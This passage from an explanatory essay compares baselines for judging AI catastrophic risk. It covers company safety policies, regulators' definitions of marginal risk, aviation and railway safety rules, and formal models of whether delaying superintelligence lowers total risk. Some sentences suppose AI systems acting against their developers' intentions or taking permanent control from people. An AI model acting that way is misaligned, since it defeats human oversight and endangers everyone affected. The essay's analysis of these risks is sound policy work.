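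They are more worried that the least careful company could set the standard for everyone. Small increases in risk can add up over many releases, but standards could fall suddenly if one company's careless release led several others to weaken their safeguards at once.

Anthropic's case for rewriting its policy is broader. It argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It adds that this has not happened yet, so the argument rests on a forecast, which favours the company's commercial interests. There is some evidence against the argument from August 2026, when OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold, without any agreement that rivals would do the same. But a company that can stop for two weeks might not be able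 to stop for a year.

Anthropic (2026) also says in its announcement of the new policy that some of the strongest safeguards may be impossible for one company to achieve. It cites a RAND report that found that protecting a model against the world's most capable state hackers is not currently possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. This is a good reason for a company not to promise to provide such security alone, but it doesn't show that the company should go on to build a model that needs it.

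Tests of dangerous abilities were also less clear than Anthropic had hoped. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer easily show that the risk is low, but the tests don't show that the risk is high. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but the ambiguous results made that harder.

Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came to view it more favourably. They thought that Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and that its old promise to do so gave it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold. Keeping the promise but using the escape clause would, in their view, have given the company a reason to claim that its marginal risk was small. They prefer an honest statement of what the company will do, backed by regular risk reports.

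Williams and Freund also see drawbacks to the change. A pause would have been a believable warning because Anthropic would have had to give something up to make it. A report that calls the risk unacceptable while the company carries on would have much less effect. Other companies may also copy the weaker promises without the reports. If no company can act alone, they think Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

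The new rules also keep some of the old incentive. Anthropic can avoid the extra disclosures by concluding that the industry's absolute risk isn't high. Outside reviewers could challenge that conclusion, but Anthropic is required to use them only when a report on a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research leaves out important information, or when the trust asks for a review.

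### What governments and public bodies leave open

California, New York and the European Union have begun to require leading developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. Official guidance on which baseline to use is much less developed.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI spells out what the AI Act requires of developers. It treats security measures, such as preventing model theft, separately from safety measures. Williams and colleagues read its security section, Commitment 6, as allowing companies to compare their models with open ones. This makes sense because a thief gains little by stealing a model when an equally capable one is free to download. Williams and colleagues find it less clear whether a company may use the same comparison to weaken its safety measures.

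The California Report on Frontier AI Policy uses the risks that society is used to from earlier technologies as its baseline. This suggests a world without modern AI, but the report doesn't specify a year. In 2025, a chatbot that could find flaws in software went beyond what most people were used to. If such chatbots become ordinary, a regulator could count them among the earlier technologies, and the baseline would then include AI.

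The International AI Safety Report 2026 leaves the choice of baseline even more open, because its definition of marginal risk allows comparison with either existing models or other technologies. This is unsurprising in a report meant to summarise evidence for governments, but a regulator that copied the definition into a rule would have to choose between them.

### Aircraft, reactors and railways

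Aviation regulators limit absolute risk. For a large passenger aircraft, each type of failure likely to destroy the aircraft must usually have a chance below about one in a billion per flight hour. Regulators derived this limit from past accidents. Serious accidents happened about once every million flight hours, and faults in aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them, or one per ten million hours. Regulators decided that new designs should do no worse. They assumed that an aircraft could fail catastrophically in about 100 ways, which left a limit of one in a billion for each.

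The aviation limit therefore began as a comparison with existing aircraft, but it doesn't rise when someone builds a more dangerous one. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax its safety rules because a competitor had killed more people. Nuclear regulators also set absolute limits, such as the British limit on the yearly risk of death to a member of the public.

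European transport regulators use a rule called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", which requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. Like the AI companies' approach, it compares a new system with those already in use, but the two rules can have opposite effects. Suppose three railways have one, two and five deaths per billion passenger-kilometres. Under GAMAB, a fourth would have to match the safest railway's rate of one. If railways could relax their standards in response to a careless rival, as some AI companies allow themselves to, the fourth could justify a rate of almost five.

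GAMAB also becomes stricter as technology improves, since each safer railway raises the standard for the next. Under the same rule, an AI developer whose new model was twice as useful to attackers could release it only if its safeguards let through at most half as many dangerous requests. That would be demanding, but it would keep risk from automatically rising with ability. The rule would not be enough if even the safest existing model were too dangerous.

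An absolute limit would cover that case, but it is harder to apply to AI than to aircraft. Engineers can test an aircraft's parts separately and compare their estimates with decades of flight records. AI developers have no comparable record of catastrophes, and new abilities can appear unexpectedly as models improve. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, says that structured safety documentation should be required before reinforcement learning continues on any leading model. The company's long-term aim is a full safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument about risk that other hazardous industries use, but it acknowledges that making one as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power is difficult.

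## Does danger from other sources make delaying AI more costly?

If advanced AI would prevent some nuclear wars or pandemics, delaying it leaves people exposed to those dangers for longer, so a delay meant to make AI safer might raise the total risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, writes that "the baseline is not safe". He thinks it is wrong to compare building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people in almost every field) to playing Russian roulette, because someone who refuses to play that game is safe. He prefers to compare it to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient.

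### State risks and step risks

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguished state risks, which grow with the time spent in a dangerous condition, from step risks, which come with a single transition. Nuclear war is a state risk because every year that countries keep nuclear weapons brings another chance of war. Building the first superintelligence is mainly a step risk because most of the danger comes during the event or soon after it. Toby Ord calls step risks "transition risks".

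Suppose the world faces a state risk of 0.1% a year until someone builds superintelligence. Building it carries a step risk of 5% and ends the state risk if it goes well. Building it in 10 years gives a total risk of about 6%, and building it in 20 years gives about 7%. But if researchers use the extra decade to cut the step risk to 3%, waiting lowers the total to about 5%.

AI systems already in use also carry a state risk. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) points out that each month gives them another chance to act against their developers' intentions. A pause in development stops the step risk while it lasts, but the state risk from existing systems continues. The fair baseline for judging a pause therefore includes the risk from today's AI.

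### The break-even rule

Let *A* be the chance that AI causes a catastrophe if people build it now, and *d* the amount by which a year's delay lowers that chance. Let *b* be the yearly background risk, and *f* the share of it that advanced AI would remove.

| Choice | Risk from AI | Background risk this year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | *A* | *b* − *f* × *b* | *A* + *b* − *f* × *b* |
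| Wait a year | *A* − *d* | *b* | *A* + *b* − *d* |

After that year, AI exists either way and the background risk is the same. Delay therefore lowers the total risk when

*d* > *f* × *b*

If the background risk is 0.5% a year and AI would remove 60% of it, delaying AI by a year reduces total risk only if it lowers AI risk by more than 0.3 percentage points.

Adding probabilities like this works well when they are small. When AI is very risky, the threshold is lower, because AI can remove background risk only if it doesn't cause a catastrophe first. A 50% chance of an AI catastrophe roughly halves the threshold. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) similarly balances safety progress against background risk. Binder was surprised by how easily accepting an AI risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

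### How the threshold depends on severity

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) uses Ord's estimates for existential catastrophe, which total about 0.002% a year for nuclear war and climate change combined. The experts' median forecast for a nuclear war that kills more than 10 million people is 5% by 2045, or about 0.25% a year.

| Harm | Yearly background risk | Threshold if AI removes all of it | Threshold if AI removes half |
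|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from nuclear war or climate change | 0.002% | 0.002 points | 0.001 points |
| Nuclear war that kills over 10 million people | 0.25% | 0.25 points | 0.125 points |

The threshold is more than a hundred times higher in the second case, even though that case leaves out climate change. Both figures may include some effects of AI, so neither is a measure of background risk alone.

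McAleese guesses that each year of safety research lowers the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by about one percentage point. That is 500 times the first threshold, so delay would still lower the total risk even if the guess were a hundred times too high.

Comparing that one point with the 0.25 would be a mistake, because *d* and *b* must refer to the same kind of event. The second case needs an estimate of how much a year's delay lowers the chance that AI kills more than 10 million people. That reduction could be larger than the reduction in existential risk, since safety work may also prevent smaller disasters. It could be smaller if the work mostly prevents futures in which AI takes permanent control without killing many people.

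Mixing the two can reverse the answer. If a year's delay lowered existential risk from AI by 0.1 points, that reduction would be well above the 0.002 threshold, but someone who used the 0.25 threshold would conclude that delay was harmful.

The rule also implies a best length of delay, because safety research probably achieves less each year as the easier problems run out. In a hypothetical example, the AI risk starts at 50% for either kind of event and falls by a tenth of its current level each year. The first year of delay removes 5 percentage points, the second 4.5, and so on. If AI would remove all the background risk, waiting stops being worthwhile after about 29 years with the threshold of 0.25 points and about 75 years with the threshold of 0.002. A hundredfold difference in background risk changes the best delay less than threefold.

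### Would advanced AI lower the other risks?

The argument against delay works only if *f* is positive. For AI in the next few years, *f* is probably negative, because AI seems more likely to raise the risk of nuclear war than to lower it, helps some attackers, and adds to emissions under current policies. If AI raised a background risk from 0.25% to 0.40%, *f* would be −60% and the threshold would be −0.15 points. Delay would then lower the total risk even if nobody used the time to make AI safer.

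Bostrom hopes that a superintelligence whose goals match people's could help governments avoid wars and counter new biological weapons. He accepts that AI just short of this level could make the world more dangerous, for instance by spreading the ability to make such weapons. Pausing at that stage could therefore add more background risk than pausing today. Suppose the yearly background risk is 0.25% today, 0.40% with nearly superhuman AI and 0.05% with a well-behaved superintelligence. A year's pause today would add 0.20 percentage points of background risk, because people would spend an extra year at 0.25% instead of 0.05%. The same pause at the intermediate stage would add 0.35 points.

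Future technologies other than AI strengthen the case for hurrying. McAleese combines Ord's estimates for engineered pandemics and for other human-made dangers, some of them unforeseen, and gets a risk of about 8% for the century. That averages 0.08% a year, forty times the figure for nuclear war and climate change. Superintelligence could help people handle these technologies safely if it came first. If it came later, people would have to survive them without its help and then face the danger from AI.

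McAleese's main objection to this reordering is that hurrying leaves less time to make AI safe. Governments could instead slow the other dangerous technologies along with AI, and speed up protective ones such as vaccines. Delaying AI might itself slow some of them, because AI can help people engineer pathogens. Even the full 0.08 points is far below McAleese's guess of one point a year, so the case for delay depends heavily on that guess.

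### Does delay buy safety?

Estimates of *d* vary widely. McAleese estimated one point a year by assuming that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that researchers would need about 50 years to solve the problem. Gan models a company that goes from automating software engineering to building AI that beats top experts at nearly everything. At full speed, this takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance that people permanently lose control. Pausing for 12 months at the start and moving the computing power for AI development to safety research lowers that chance by 60 points, to 15%.

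Gan's numbers come from the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan stresses that nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides. If the research achieves nothing, the pause only adds time with the existing systems. Even if the research is productive, it can come too late. In Gan's scenario, a short pause with extra safety research adds risk if it begins after about month 17. By then the current model is already dangerous, and little future danger remains for new knowledge to prevent.

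Bostrom favours moving quickly until superintelligence is nearly ready and then pausing for months or a few years, because researchers could then test the real system instead of guessing what it will be like. Gan's results support this only in part. With steady research productivity and lasting knowledge, an immediate pause was best. When productivity tripled over the 18 months and half of the early knowledge became useless, the best time to start the pause was month 9, but this lowered the risk by 47.9 points, compared with 44.8 for an immediate pause. Waiting gained little, and it would be harmful if the company missed the right moment.

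Competitors could cancel the benefit of delay. The AI Futures Project estimates that if the leading country stopped, its closest rival would need about a year to catch up. McAleese worries that cheaper hardware would let more groups build superintelligence, including some that can't afford safety staff. Bostrom adds that work could move to less careful countries or secret programmes. If a year of research lowered AI risk by one point but new competitors raised it by 1.2 points, *d* would be −0.2, and delay would be harmful even with no background risk.

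Developers' eagerness to build AI quickly is poor evidence that speed is worthwhile. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents a model in which firms race to build human-level AI if the market is large enough, even though reaching it has negative expected value. An agreement that slowed every firm would improve safety more than a pause by one, because it would allow more time for research without giving rivals the lead.

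### Does faster growth make the world safer?

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) give a more general argument against slowing technology. They observe that if progress stopped altogether, some risk would remain every year, so a catastrophe would eventually become certain. Faster progress shortens the time people spend at each dangerous level of technology. It also makes people richer, and richer people will give up more consumption for safety. Risk could therefore rise and then fall as technology advances.

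In one example, the risk is 0.1% a year and the chance of long-term survival is about 65%. Suddenly gaining ten years' worth of progress raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

This argument doesn't show that hurrying AI is safe, because it is about speeding up all technologies evenly. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that speeding up only some could have different effects. The argument is also strongest for state risks. If each new technology carries a fixed step risk and people will develop it sooner or later, speed doesn't change the total risk from those steps. If haste makes a step more dangerous, slower progress can be safer. In the 2025 version of their paper, they conclude that the growth rate with the least risk is typically above zero, which is compatible with slowing AI down from a very fast pace.

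Their argument that wealth brings safety also assumes that governments respond sensibly to danger. Carl Shulman objected, in an online discussion of an earlier version, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, that fear of being conquered can drive countries to build dangerous weapons however rich they are. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) adds that AI's values might become fixed before people realise they need to spend more on safety. Both objections are serious for AI because rivalry is strong and progress is quick.

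Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, assumes the opposite, that stopping AI removes all the danger, and asks how much risk economic growth could justify. In the model, each year of AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of human extinction. Jones values a year of life at six times a year's consumption, so the 1% risk is equivalent to losing 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% gain. If the risk is 2%, the equivalent loss is 12%, which is more than the gain, and people should stop AI at once.

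As people get richer, life becomes more valuable relative to extra consumption, so at some point they should stop risking extinction for more growth. If each doubling of income adds the same amount of wellbeing, that point comes after 40 years, when people are 55 times as rich and have run a one-in-three risk of extinction. If extra income loses its value somewhat faster, they should stop after four and a half years, after running a 4% risk. Higher incomes alone are therefore a weak reason to accept a large risk. Jones makes an exception for AI that lets people live longer, because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra income does.

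### Do deaths from disease belong in the baseline?

Much of Bostrom's case rests on that exception. About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from ageing and disease, and he expects superintelligence to cure nearly all of these conditions. If everyone then had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, people could expect to live about 1,400 more years instead of 40. Let *x* be the chance that superintelligence kills everyone. Building it now, compared with never building it, raises the life expectancy of people alive today if

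(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, so *x* < 97%

The result depends on the size of the medical gain. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the highest acceptable risk would be 33% (1 − 40 ÷ 60).

People can also build it later, so Bostrom works out the best delay:

best delay = (1 ÷ *r*) × ln[*p* × (*m* + *r*) ÷ (*m* − *n*)]

Here *p* is the initial risk that AI kills everyone and *r* is the rate at which safety work shrinks it. The yearly death rate is *m* before superintelligence and *n* after it. Bostrom sets *m* at 2.5% and *n* at about 0.07%, which gives these delays:

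| Yearly fall in AI risk, as a share of what remains | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

If AI safety improves slowly, then under the formula it is better to go ahead with AI immediately, even at a 50% risk of extinction, because too many people would die while waiting for a small reduction in that risk.

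The 2.5% annual death rate makes short delays look too costly. A constant rate of 2.5% gives people an average of 40 more years, but the current 170,000 deaths a day amount to only about 0.75% of the world's population a year, because most people alive today are fairly young and their risk of dying rises later. If AI would prevent nearly all deaths, the break-even threshold for a one-year delay is about 0.75 percentage points using the actual death rate. McAleese's guess of one point is above that but well below 2.5, so the choice of death rate can decide whether a year's delay is worthwhile.

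Delaying superintelligence would do less harm if medicine improved in the meantime. Bostrom accepts that if anti-ageing treatments arrived without superintelligence, it might make sense to wait 50 years. Less capable AI could help develop such treatments, so slowing the most dangerous systems wouldn't necessarily sacrifice all of the medical benefit.

Deaths from disease belong in the baseline if the aim is to lengthen the lives of people alive today, but not if the aim is to compare existential risks, because humanity survives them. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* deliberately considers only people alive today. In a note above the forum version, he says he set aside an analysis aimed at minimising existential risk, and that other important factors would also affect the best timing.

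The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that this leaves out future generations, whom many people alive today care about. He also doubts that most people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe for the prospect of living to 1,000, though he cites no survey. His stronger objection is about consent. A company that builds superintelligence takes the risk on behalf of everyone, unlike a patient who chooses to have risky surgery, and Häggström thinks it should first get the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Even people who care only about their own survival would disagree about when to go ahead, because the old and the sick have the most to gain from speed, while healthy young people have time to wait for a safer system.
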